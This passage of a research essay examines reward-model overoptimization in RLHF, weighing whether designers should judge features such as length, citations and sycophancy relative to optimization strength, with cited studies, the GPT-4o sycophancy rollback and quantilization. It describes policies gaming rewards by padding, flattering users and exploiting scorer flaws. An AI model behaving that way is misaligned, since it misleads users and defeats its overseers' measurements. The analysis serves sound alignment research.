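The instructions told the model to put its answer on the last line. The length reward kept increasing up to about 308 words, but responses were limited to 256 tokens, which is fewer than 308 words. Responses averaged 136 tokens near the start of training and exactly 256 at the end, so the limit could have cut off the answer. The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and the paper notes that a test with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations. The model was right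 on 65.7% of the 35 or so questions it still answered, compared with 55.6% before training, but that is too few answers to show whether its legal reasoning had changed.

A designer could not have told from the reward weights alone that length would grow the most. It had the smallest weight but grew by 1.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 for legal vocabulary and 0.56 for citations. One likely reason is that the untrained model already wrote answers of many lengths, so training had plenty to select from, but it included a citation in only about one in 18 answers.

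The paper reports accuracy at three early points in training, measured on 84 questions:

| Training step | KL in nats | Reward score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33.3% |

The KL figures are almost certainly averages per token. A divergence of 0.0073 nats from the reference policy over whole answers could change the probability of any outcome by at most about six percentage points, but accuracy fell by far more.

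Accuracy declined from the first checkpoint to the last, with no initial improvement. Even before training, a score that consisted almost entirely of length was slightly lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so a designer who checked would have had no reason to endorse the length bonus, even for choosing among four drafts. The run shows a bad feature doing more damage as optimization continued, rather than a useful feature turning bad. It used only one model, one random seed and one set of weights.

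### Agreement with the user

The most direct test of whether more optimization amplifies a feature is on sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* compared the reward scores of agreeing and correcting answers, and found that agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The paper then applied best-of-n with increasing n. As n grew, sycophantic answers became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The paper had sorted the prompts using scores for a different model's answers, so the sorting was a real prediction of how best-of-n would change sycophancy.

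The same reward thus made one policy more sycophantic on some questions and less on others. A version of the policy trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting point over the full set of prompts, even though corrections scored higher on most of them.

Average scores can mislead even on a single prompt. The paper shows in theory that a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse the effect under strong optimization. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers correct the user and score 1. The other half agree, and 95% of those score 0 while 5% are so charming that they score 5. Agreeing answers average 0.25, so the reward seems to favor correction. When the company picks the highest-scoring of four drafts, the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 15%. With 64 drafts it rises to 80%, because one of the charming answers is usually among them. A designer who had measured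 only the averages would have endorsed this reward, which would have been right for four drafts but not for 64.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, planted a feature in the training data so they could track it. In their prompts, a user suggested the correct answer but expressed doubt. The phrase "Yes, you are right." began the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. If each answer had independently had an 80% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would have contained it for about one prompt in 70,000.

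Fine-tuning on the preferred answers had already taught the policy the phrase before reward training began. But the figure was only 19.78% when the reward model had been trained to make its scores independent of the phrase, so most of the difference came from the reward. The experiment didn't vary optimization strength. The phrase was true on these prompts, which makes it a good example of a feature that is harmless where it is learned but could mislead a user who is wrong.

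The best-known real case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After the update, the model told a user who felt like a god that this was incredibly powerful. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

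Among other changes, OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Although each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

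As far as the account shows, the change was in the mix of rewards, not the overall strength of optimization. For a single feature, the two can have the same effect. In the bell-curve example, a feature with weight c in the reward moves by c·λ, so doubling c moves it as far as doubling the optimization strength λ. A team can therefore make a tolerable preference for warmth dangerous by increasing its weight, without training longer or loosening the KL penalty. However, the GPT-4o case is weak evidence for any particular explanation, because OpenAI made several changes at once and describes its own explanation as an early assessment.

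Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. Users' approval after a brief trial was a poor guide to whether people should want the model as a regular confidant.

*One Bias After Another* tested newer reward models and found that they still prefer agreement. The paper tried to remove this preference by deleting the corresponding direction from each model's internal activations. The same method worked reasonably well on the preference for length, but it couldn't reduce the preference for harmful agreement without also reducing the preference for helpful agreement or causing other losses.

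### Features that training never finds

A reward model can strongly favor a feature that no policy learns. Triple spaces between words raised Skywork-V2-8B's scores on political questions by about 1.2 points, but none of the sampled answers contained them. If the reference policy used triple spaces in one answer per billion, the ideal penalized policy at β = 0.05 would multiply the odds by exp(1.2/0.05), or about 26 billion, and write 96% of its answers that way. A real run that sampled 15,000 answers, about as many as the legal model's run, would have roughly one chance in 67,000 of producing even one with triple spaces. Reinforcement learning can directly reward only what the policy writes, so the run would almost certainly end without triple spaces.

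Training amplifies a feature more slowly when it is rare. If the reward adds the same amount to every answer with the feature, weak optimization changes the share of answers with the feature, p, at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 for a feature in half of all answers and about 0.001 for a feature in one answer in a thousand, so the common feature's share initially grows about 250 times as fast.

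A policy in training may not easily find the feature either. The search by Wang and colleagues arrived at triple spaces after one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. It first proposed spelling and typing errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40, then repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76, and finally extra spaces, which raised it by 0.91. The search could continue through the first two proposals because it was also looking for features that the judge disfavored. Training a policy for higher reward would have discouraged both.

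A designer might reasonably ignore a flaw if the policy is very unlikely to produce outputs that exploit it, but that likelihood depends on the reference policy and the prompts, and both can change. Citations were rare in the legal model's answers at first, but training made them about eleven times as common. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained mentions of goblins before anyone had worked out where they came from. If users start pasting in text with odd spacing and the chatbot copies it, the chance of a triple space will rise above one in a billion.

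### Whole rewards and single features

The evidence that heavy optimization can spoil a whole reward is considerably stronger than the evidence about any single feature. It includes the curves found by Gao and colleagues, as well as measurements of how reward models lose accuracy during training. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted a policy's answers by whether they contained any token that was unlikely at that point given the reward model's training data. Such answers became more common as reinforcement learning continued. The reward model agreed with a stronger gold model on 75.91% of comparisons when the answers had no such token, but on only 58.10% when they did, which is not much better than guessing. This explains why a score might become unreliable, but it doesn't identify the features responsible.

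It is well established that optimization can make a single feature more common when the reward favors it. The planted phrase became more common when only the reward changed, and sycophancy became more common when only the strength of best-of-n optimization changed. There is much less evidence that a feature can improve answers under light optimization but make them worse under heavy optimization. Sycophancy was bad from the start, and Singhal and colleagues' results for length have other explanations.

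A convincing test would compare the same reward with and without its sensitivity to one feature, measuring answer quality at several optimization strengths. *One Bias After Another* did part of this by removing the length-related direction from five reward models and using each to choose among 64 answers to mathematics questions. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, so at n = 64 the models' sensitivity to length, which favored long answers in some models and short ones in others, had lowered it by 0.7 percentage points. Testing only one value of n leaves open whether the loss grows as n increases. Gao and colleagues used best-of-n with n up to 60,000, so the same comparison could be run over a much wider range.

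## The case for judging a feature by the intended strength of optimization

A team that knows it will use a reward model to pick among four drafts can judge the length bonus by its effect on the answers users will receive, without deciding whether favoring length is good in general. Designers endorse a feature for a given level of optimization if, knowing the outputs that level produces, they would prefer that the reward respond to the feature. The team can therefore reach one verdict on the length bonus for picking among four drafts and a different one for a training run.

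The definition considers all the outputs of a regime together, so it covers a feature like OpenAI's goblins, which are charming in a single output but become tiresome when they appear in many. It also requires a preference, so if the outputs would be equally good either way, the designers haven't endorsed anything. The designers also have to say whether the comparison holds KL divergence or λ fixed, because the break-even strength depends on that choice.

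### At the intended strength, or at every strength up to it

Designers could require a feature to help at the strength they intend, or at every strength up to it. The choice doesn't matter for the length bonus in the bell-curve example, which helps at every strength below its break-even point, but it does matter for a feature that does harm at low strengths and good at higher ones.

The earlier example, in which quality falls and then rises, can serve as such a case. Suppose its reward ranks drafts only by number of citations. Drafts in the bottom half have none, the poor drafts above them have a few decorative ones, and the excellent top 5% cite their sources thoroughly. The top-ranked of 64 drafts is nearly always one of the excellent ones, so a company that intends to use 64 drafts would endorse the reward's response to citations.

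Then traffic spikes, and the company cuts the number of drafts to four to save computing time. The winner now usually has decorative citations, and average quality is worse than with no selection. The reward model's response to citations does harm at any number of drafts from two to six. The company would have found this problem in advance if it had required a benefit at every number of drafts up to 64.

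The stricter requirement is safer because systems often run below their planned strength. A training run passes through all the lower strengths on the way to the planned one, and developers may well release an early checkpoint. But the stricter requirement makes the company give up a feature that would have worked very well at 64 drafts. Neither version protects against optimization above the intended strength.

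### The argument

The case for regime-relative endorsement rests on four premises:

1. What matters about a reward's response to a feature is its effect on the outputs produced.
2. That effect can be good at one optimization strength and bad at another.
3. Designers can state the strength they intend.
4. Rejecting every feature that would fail under unlimited optimization discards useful information, since almost all learned features would fail.

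The premise about lost information is a reply to anyone who accepts that a feature's effect depends on the strength of optimization but would still prefer to discard any doubtful feature.

As a matter of arithmetic, a feature's effect can certainly change sign as optimization gets stronger, though few experiments isolate a single feature well enough to show this. Weak optimization isn't automatically harmless, either. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that best-of-n already exploits reward models' preferences for particular formats. The argument doesn't require every feature's effect to change sign. When the sign never changes, as with a genuine sensitivity to correctness, the verdict is the same at every strength, and designers lose nothing by considering the strength they intend to use.

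Designers can easily state the strength of best-of-n, which is a single whole number. For a training run, they need to set a ceiling on KL divergence and probably one on the feature itself, such as 300 words per answer. Whether anyone will keep to the stated strength is a separate concern. The definition also requires that designers be informed of the outputs, which is harder. With best-of-n, the company can generate outputs with and without the length bonus in an afternoon and have people compare the highest-scoring ones. With reinforcement learning, someone has to train the policy before there are any outputs to judge, so the designers need a pilot run, or two if they want to see what happens without the feature.

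### Features that designers reject for their own sake

One objection to judging a feature by its effects is that some features, such as triple spaces, are no reason to prefer an answer. Wang and colleagues classify triple spaces as a bias without asking how hard anyone will optimize the reward, and that seems right.

For four drafts that never contain triple spaces, the regime-relative view agrees that there is nothing to endorse, because the reward model's response to them has no effect. The views diverge only if triple spacing happens to be informative. Suppose the drafts come from two models, and the more accurate one has picked up a habit of triple spacing. A reward for triple spaces would then select more accurate answers, and designers might prefer it to no reward at all. The objector is right that spacing still isn't a reason to prefer an answer, but neither is length. Both are evidence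 of something else that people want, and a rule against rewarding mere evidence would exclude most of what a reward model can use. Spacing is a poor thing to rely on because it stops being evidence as soon as someone changes the models. The designers would also do much better to use the accurate model for every draft, an option left out of a comparison between rewarding triple spaces and ignoring them.

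Flattery is a harder case for this view because people object to it on principle. The view can account for part of that objection. If flattering users treats them badly, then outputs with more flattery are worse, and designers who look at those outputs will count that against the reward. This covers every strength of optimization at which the reward makes flattery more common without a compensating benefit.

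The argument doesn't address a regime in which flattering drafts happen to be better. Flattery might come more often with patient explanations for beginners, for example, so that rewarding it gives users better answers on balance. A designer who cares only about outputs would accept the reward. One who thinks a system shouldn't choose an answer because it flatters would refuse, regardless of any information about outputs. Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it evaluates outcomes regardless of how they came about, and deontological if it evaluates actions directly. The second designer applies the deontological standard to the reward model's choices and so rejects the premise about effects.

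I don't see a reply that removes this disagreement.

Most features, such as long answers or bold text, draw hardly any principled objection, though. Where designers do reject a feature outright, they may lose very little. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, strongly tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. A refusal lowered an answer's win rate by 31%. Relabeling the harmful examples raised a reward model's safety score by 37% on RewardBench 2, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models, without reducing its overall performance.

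### What a reward model loses without its weak features

If dropping a feature generally does so little harm, the premise about lost information is doubtful. Length is the feature that researchers have tried hardest to remove. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a curve to the relation between an answer's length and its score, then trained the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with the curve. The table shows how often two reward models agreed with annotators before and after this training.

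| Reward model | All pairs | Annotators chose the longer answer | Annotators chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length removed | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, length removed | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The overall figures hardly changed because each reward model got much worse on pairs where the longer answer was better and improved substantially on the rest. Annotators chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so simply picking the longer answer beats guessing on this test.

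Zhao and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers, which is light optimization of about 1.2 nats. With length removed from the reward, the chosen answers were shorter, and their win rate against a fixed set of reference answers rose from 73.8% to 76.4% for the Qwen model and from 65.8% to 67.8% for the Gemma model. This counts against the regime-relative view, under which the length bonus should help when picking among a few drafts. The evidence isn't decisive, because the treated models went through an extra stage of training that may have improved them in other ways, and because GPT-4 judged the answers. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that a weak feature helps under light optimization just because it correlates with quality.

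*One Bias After Another* gives similar figures for five reward models. Removing their activation directions for length, an answer's position in a list and expressions of uncertainty lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper also shows that the loss depends on the model. In another test, it appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the highest-scoring level correlated with correctness. For one 8-billion-parameter model, removing the response to stated confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, which had been using confidence sensibly, removing the whole response cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged.

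How one removes a feature matters as much as whether one removes it. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, planted a preference for bold text and lists by adding a small number of mislabeled pairs to the training data. Leaving those pairs out removed the preference but lowered accuracy on all four parts of the original RewardBench, by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Their method kept the pairs but penalized the model for encoding information about format, and it raised accuracy on three of the four parts. The drop in accuracy from leaving the pairs out is odd, since they contained no information about quality. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain some of it.

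Li and colleagues' method only weakened the reward model's response to length, reducing the correlation between length and score from 0.53 to 0.47. A policy trained on the resulting reward gained 3.4 points over the baseline across nine benchmarks, while subtracting a flat 0.001 points per token from the reward instead led to a loss of 1.5 points. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which adjusts individual neurons when the reward model is in use, improved accuracy whether annotators preferred the longer or the shorter answer. When the feature was the number of paragraphs, the same method reduced accuracy for one kind of pair.

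Rejecting any single feature therefore loses around a percentage point, and sometimes brings a gain. But the premise is about rejecting every feature that would eventually fail, and small losses add up. Suppose the reward in the bell-curve example has ten independent features that all behave like length, each helpful near its average and harmful far above it. At 0.64 nats, roughly the strength of picking among four drafts, dropping all ten loses 21% of the gain in quality, compared with 2.5% for dropping the only such feature in a reward that has just one. The ten features together stay worthwhile up to about 8 nats. By 54.5 nats they have cut the gain from 10.4 to about 4.1, and the designers should have dropped them all.

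The best basis for guessing whether almost all learned features would fail is the work of Movva and colleagues. They trained a small network to pick out recurring differences between paired answers and had a language model describe each one. On average, these describable features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. LMArena's voters favored headings, lists and bold text. Annotators in other datasets favored direct advice over clarifying questions, and optimistic framing that left out criticism. A chatbot optimized to the limit for these preferences would format everything, never ask what the user meant and never say that a plan is bad. It is hard to find a feature on their lists that one would want without limit.

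The lists leave out the features most likely to survive, because questions with objectively correct answers had been removed. The 67% also isn't the share that a reward model would lose, since other features could partly replace the missing ones. On these measurements, the premise about lost information is plausible for a strict rule applied to every feature, but weak as a defense of any particular feature. Measuring the loss would require a reward model that responds only to features its designers would accept at any strength of optimization, and nobody seems to have built one.

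### Validity in educational testing

People who design school and university tests have long argued over whether a test can be valid in itself. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the American professional standards, which tie validity to evidence about scores "for proposed uses of tests". *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* cites a 1989 definition of validity by the psychologist Samuel Messick that covers actions based on scores as well as conclusions drawn from them. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, says that one validates a proposed interpretation or use rather than the test. A reading test could be valid for deciding which pupils need extra help but not for deciding which teachers to dismiss.

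Kane's method is to write out the assumptions that lead from the test responses to the intended use, then check each one. The company could do the same for its length bonus. Using the bonus to choose among four drafts assumes that drafts stay between 150 and 250 words, that longer drafts in that range tend to contain more, and that nobody is padding them to win. The company can check all of these on existing drafts. For the training run, the first assumption is false and the last is doubtful, so the argument for using the bonus there fails even if the company learns nothing new about the reward model.

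Raising the stakes of a test is like optimizing a reward harder. A test of basic skills samples from what pupils know when the score has no consequences, but critics expect teachers whose pay depends on the score to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of whatever the test covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe this dispute and mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. Her pupils' scores rose for a reason unrelated to what they had learned, much as padding raises a reward score. One case of cheating doesn't show how much high stakes usually inflate scores.

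The comparison between school tests and reward models is limited because they differ in what makes a use acceptable. A test user needs the score to support a claim about the pupil. A company choosing among drafts needs less, because the top-scoring draft may still be the best one even though its score usually overstates its quality. The two also differ in scale, since a pupil sits a test a few times, while a training algorithm scores a policy's answers thousands of times and changes the policy after every batch.

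Some theorists object that the use-based definition conflates what a score means with what people ought to do with it. A similar objection applies to endorsement. Whether the length bonus tracks thoroughness among ordinary drafts does not depend on what the company does next, so a designer could report that finding separately from any judgment about a use.

### Incentives when some of the work goes unmeasured

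Holmstrom and Milgrom's own subject is why employers so often pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. In their model a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Pay rises with measured performance at rates α, one for each measure. A good contract maximizes the joint surplus of employer and worker:

surplus = B(t) − C(t) − ½ · r · αᵀΣα

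Here t is the effort on each task, B is the employer's benefit, C is the worker's cost, Σ describes the noise in the measurements, and r is the worker's aversion to risk. The employer chooses α, but the worker chooses t to maximize pay minus cost.

Suppose a worker will put in eight hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they are split between quantity and quality. The employer's benefit is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so an even split gives 16. The employer can measure only quantity. If it pays even a tiny bonus for quantity, the worker moves all eight hours there and the benefit falls to zero, so a fixed wage is better than any bonus. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that incentives for one task should get weaker as competing tasks get harder to measure.

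Designers face a similar problem when their reward model measures length and vocabulary better than accuracy, and a natural conclusion is that they should optimize against it less. A KL limit also works somewhat like the fixed working day, since a policy that uses KL on length has less left for everything else.

But the worker in the example jumps to the measured task at the first hint of a bonus, so no strength above zero is safe. A policy under a KL penalty moves gradually, and at first it improves if its reward correlates with quality. The economic model therefore gives a reason for caution about strength without supporting the claim that a flawed incentive is fine in small doses. It also treats the worker as someone who understands both tasks and chooses between them, whereas a training algorithm can only reinforce what the policy happens to write. And the term for risk has no obvious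 counterpart, since a policy has no income to worry about. (Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the problem can arise without risk aversion.)

They also suggest a remedy other than weak incentives. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A developer could likewise optimize hard on mathematics problems with checkable answers and lightly on requests for advice. That would work for two models, but in a single model, habits learned under one reward can spread, as the goblins did beyond the Nerdy personality.

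### Choosing a strength that the reward can bear

Designers can also take the reward as given, flaws included, and ask how hard to optimize it, rather than fixing the strength and asking which features to keep. Soft optimization methods, commonly early stopping and KL penalties, deliberately stop short of the highest score. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limits on how much an agent learns about its environment, and point out that such limits also reduce the value a system can produce.

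A quantilizer is a simple kind of soft optimizer with a guarantee attached. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by score and picks at random from the top share q, where q might be 10%. Applied to Gans's three-answer example, in which the worst answer, C, has the highest score and a 2% share of ordinary outputs, it gives these results:

| Share kept (q) | How often it picks C | Expected acceptability |
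|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 25% | 8% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

Quantilization, which samples from the top fraction q of the reference policy's outputs as ranked by the reward model, can make no output more than 1/q times as common as it was under that policy, whatever the reward model's errors. Best-of-n sampling can make no output more than n times as common. A policy trained with a KL penalty has such a limit only if the reward model's scores have a maximum. If the scores span five points, the limit is about 150 times when the penalty coefficient β is 1 and about 22,000 times when β is 0.5.

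The company could use this to choose an optimization strength without understanding the reward model. If 0.1% of its chatbot's ordinary answers are padded badly enough to annoy people, and the company can tolerate 1%, then it can accept a tenfold increase. It could therefore use a quantilizer with q = 10%, or best-of-n with ten drafts.

The guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so it gives little protection if that policy already does something harmful fairly often. It also weakens over long sequences of actions. An agent that picks from the top half of its options twenty times in a row can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

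The best optimization strength for the reward as a whole can be one at which some features don't deserve endorsement. In the bell-curve example, total quality keeps rising long after the length bonus has started to do harm. A team that can't change its reward model should therefore optimize well past the point where it would stop endorsing the length bonus. If the team can change the model, it should choose the strength first and then shrink or remove the bonus.

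## The case for a verdict that holds at any strength

The company can accept the length bonus for choosing among four drafts and refuse it for training only if someone always knows how hard the company is optimizing the reward. A critic would ask why the company wants this reward at all, since it scores a padded 1,500-word answer with a mistake above a correct 250-word one. Using the reward on only four drafts hides this flaw without correcting it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes how strong optimization can turn small imperfections in a reward into systematic exploitation. The critic would say designers should address those imperfections rather than rely on optimization staying weak.

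### Imagining the target fully maximized

Garrabrant (2018) argues in *Robustness to Scale* that a plan for building safe AI should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the AI's capabilities change. A system is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on its being too weak to cause trouble. One way to check is to imagine that the AI has maximized whatever it is optimizing for and consider what would result.

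The test also applies to reward features, although capability isn't the same as optimization strength. Length fails the test because a fully maximized length bonus produces text that never ends, while giving the right dose of a medicine passes. A feature that an answer can have only once may also do little harm, since most users could tolerate "Hope this helps!" at the end of every answer. But most of the preferences that Movva and colleagues found would fail.

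Garrabrant describes two other kinds of robustness. A system that is robust to scaling down doesn't depend on being powerful enough. The reward for citations lacks this property because it helps with 64 drafts but does harm with four. A system that is robust to relative scale doesn't depend on its parts being about equally powerful. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A policy in training and its reward model are such a pair, and usually only the policy improves during the run.

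Garrabrant doesn't insist that every system pass. Robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve, so we may have to depend on systems that lack it and "be careful not to push them too far". The company does roughly this when it stops at four drafts. Garrabrant asks only that people who choose this option do so knowingly, and worries about it mainly because AI capabilities could grow a lot in a short time.

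### The rocket with a rare bug

Yudkowsky (2016) proposes a stricter standard in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. If an AI would do something destructive once it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose, its programmers should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the situation. Yudkowsky compares this to NASA discovering that a rocket's engines would explode if four planets lined up. Even if the next alignment were a hundred years away, the engineers would conclude that the rocket's program handles some general case wrongly and that the alignment is just one way to expose the fault.

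The length bonus fits this description surprisingly well. In the bell-curve example, leaving the term −0.2f² out of the reward is disastrous at high strength, but it also reduces the improvement at low strength. At λ = 2.5, the bonus improves answers by 0.11 over no bonus, while a reward that included the term would improve them by 0.18. The spurious score in Gans's three-answer example also did some damage with only four drafts.

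Other flaws, such as a reward for triple spaces, do no harm until optimization is strong enough to find them. Yudkowsky would still object, because in the essay he treats any search for something harmful as a bug, even if the programmers strongly expect the search to fail. Training against a reward that favors triple spaces is such a search, even when the chance of sampling them is only one in 67,000.

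The comparison with rocket software assumes that a correct program exists and that the engineers can write it. Nobody can fix a reward model's length bonus by editing a line of code. Engineers also approve many structures that would fail under enough stress. A bridge that would collapse under ten times its permitted load isn't defective. Its engineers know roughly what it can carry, and the authorities keep heavier trucks off it. The length bonus is more like the bridge than the rocket if its designers know its limit and can enforce it.

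The case for an unconditional verdict also depends on the stakes. Yudkowsky proposes the test for advanced agents that act in the real world, where a single failure could be catastrophic. If a chatbot writes too much, its developers can correct it later. The case is therefore much stronger for a reward used to train an agent to run an energy grid than for one used to choose among drafts.

### Relying on a limit that one can state precisely

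A commenter on Arbital's copy of the essay, *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, raised a similar objection. The commenter, whom a later comment calls Paul, asks whether an AI made of many subsystems has to stay safe even if one of them becomes omniscient and the others don't. Paul writes that this would be nice to have but is ambitious, and that such a gap is unlikely to open up unnoticed. One could respond that if a large enough gap would be dangerous, nobody should trust the real gap to be small enough. Paul doesn't find this compelling when "we can say relatively precisely what kind of differential is small enough".

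The reply is that the designers should have made the AI detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut the system down. Paul is also asked to explain what would keep the AI safe if one part did get too far ahead. According to the last comment, Paul had said that the scenario was unlikely, not that it was safe.

Paul's position works well for best-of-n. A limit of four drafts is precise, and it guarantees that no answer becomes more than four times as common as before, whatever is wrong with the reward. A KL limit is just as precise, but it does little to limit any one feature, as the example of compliments showed. A team can also set a precise limit that is wrong, for instance by allowing 10 nats when the length bonus stops helping at 3.5.

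A defender of the reply has a good answer to the enforcement problem, which is to build the limit into the system. The company could set its training script to stop when the average answer passes 300 words, or change the reward so that it gives no credit for words beyond the length of the longest answers that annotators judged. The second change would protect anyone who later used the reward model, even if they had never heard of the limit.

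### How the intended strength changes

People use one reward model at several strengths. Zhao and colleagues used theirs to pick the best of eight answers, at about 1.2 nats, and to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers for training a policy by DPO. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used the same rewards to choose among as many as 191 drafts, which is about 4.3 nats by the usual formula, and to train policies that moved about 14 nats. In the bell-curve example, the length bonus would still be slightly useful for choosing among 191 drafts but harmful in the training run. Both teams reused their rewards knowingly, to compare methods, so these cases aren't evidence that reuse is careless. But when a developer publishes a reward model's weights, strangers decide how hard to optimize it.

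A verdict that is right for a short training run can also become wrong in a longer one. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the best weights for combining several rewards depend on how long training will last. They tuned the reward weights for an ordinary PPO run of 128,000 steps, then trained for three times as long. The fixed weights held up less well than a method that kept adjusting them. The experiment tested the effect of extending a run but didn't measure how often developers do so.

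The evidence on more capable policies is mixed, since the results of Raychev and colleagues depended on the kind of judge. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* argues that looking successful usually goes with being helpful and honest until an AI has enough freedom and ability to subvert oversight. The argument is plausible, but the post's experiments don't test it.

Outputs do feed later models, as OpenAI's goblins showed when they turned up in fine-tuning data.

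None of this refutes the view that endorsement depends on how hard the reward is optimized. Its defenders can rightly say that a new use calls for a new verdict, but somebody has to notice that the use is new. A small team that trains its own reward model and discards it afterwards can probably do that. A publisher of open weights can't, so it has a much better reason to want a verdict that doesn't depend on the user.

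### Leaving a safety margin

A compromise is to require a feature to stay acceptable well beyond the planned optimization strength. Developers already do something similar for whole rewards. Dai and colleagues trained policies several times without a KL penalty and compared the results with a gold model to find the points where more reward begins to lower true quality. They then used the most conservative of these points.

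Such caution can lower final performance. Moskovitz and colleagues tried stopping thresholds 10% below and 10% above their estimates. With the lower thresholds, performance rose faster at first but leveled off at a worse value. With the higher ones, the policy optimized the rewards past the point where they were useful, and performance was also worse.

With a single feature, designers can make the verdict hold over a wider range of strengths while giving up fairly little of the benefit. In the bell-curve example, the best weight for length at a given λ is 0.75/λ, and a bonus with that weight breaks even at twice the planned λ. If the designers use half that weight, they keep 75% of the benefit at the planned λ. The bonus is then exactly the right size at twice the planned λ and breaks even at four times. A quarter of the best weight keeps 44% of the benefit at the planned λ and breaks even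 at eight times.

However, whether a margin is generous depends on the units. Best-of-4 is a hundredfold below the break-even point of about 400 drafts, but only about eightfold below it in nats. More importantly, a margin covers gradual change, such as a run that lasts longer than planned. Moving from four drafts to a training run of 200 nats is a 300-fold increase in nats, and hardly any useful feature would qualify if the required margin were that wide. A margin in nats also doesn't help if changing the method itself breaks the link between length and thoroughness.

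### Changing the curve of the reward

If the reward for length stopped rising where quality did, the designers wouldn't need to plan for a particular optimization strength. In the bell-curve example, they can add −0.2f² to the reward, which then matches true quality exactly. As optimization gets stronger, the average length levels off at 219 words, and the response to length helps at every λ.

Real reward models don't come with a formula to correct, so researchers have mostly reshaped the whole score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues replace the reward r with

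u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula for turning a difference in scores into a probability, and r_ref is the score of an answer that is good enough. For helpfulness, they set it at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. Well below this reference, u rises almost as fast as r. Above it, u flattens out and never exceeds zero.

In one example, one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Most readers would barely notice the difference between them. With a penalty coefficient of 1, training on r multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by 10, while training on u multiplies it by only 1.01.

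Two separate evaluator models compared policies trained at many penalty strengths, and at every KL distance they preferred the policies trained on the transformed reward. Policies trained on the raw reward increasingly wrote lists when they were meant to be helpful, and told users to consult a professional when they were meant to be harmless. The transformation substantially reduced both behaviors.

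But u always ranks answers to a prompt in the same order as r, so it makes no difference to best-of-n with a single reward model. A draft that wins because of its length still wins. The incentive to pad a poor answer also remains. In the opening example, growing from 250 to 1,500 words earns 1.25 points. For an answer three points below the reference, u preserves 1.14 of those points, while for one three points above, it preserves 0.03. The transformation removes almost all the reward for padding answers that are already good, but it doesn't take into account the length at which quality peaks.

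Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of reshaping or repairing a reward. Their own method uses σ(r − r_ref) itself, which lies between 0 and 1. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass through the data and had a language model compare its answers with the starting policy's. The table shows some of the length-corrected win rates.

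| Reward used in training | Win rate, corrected for length | Average length relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
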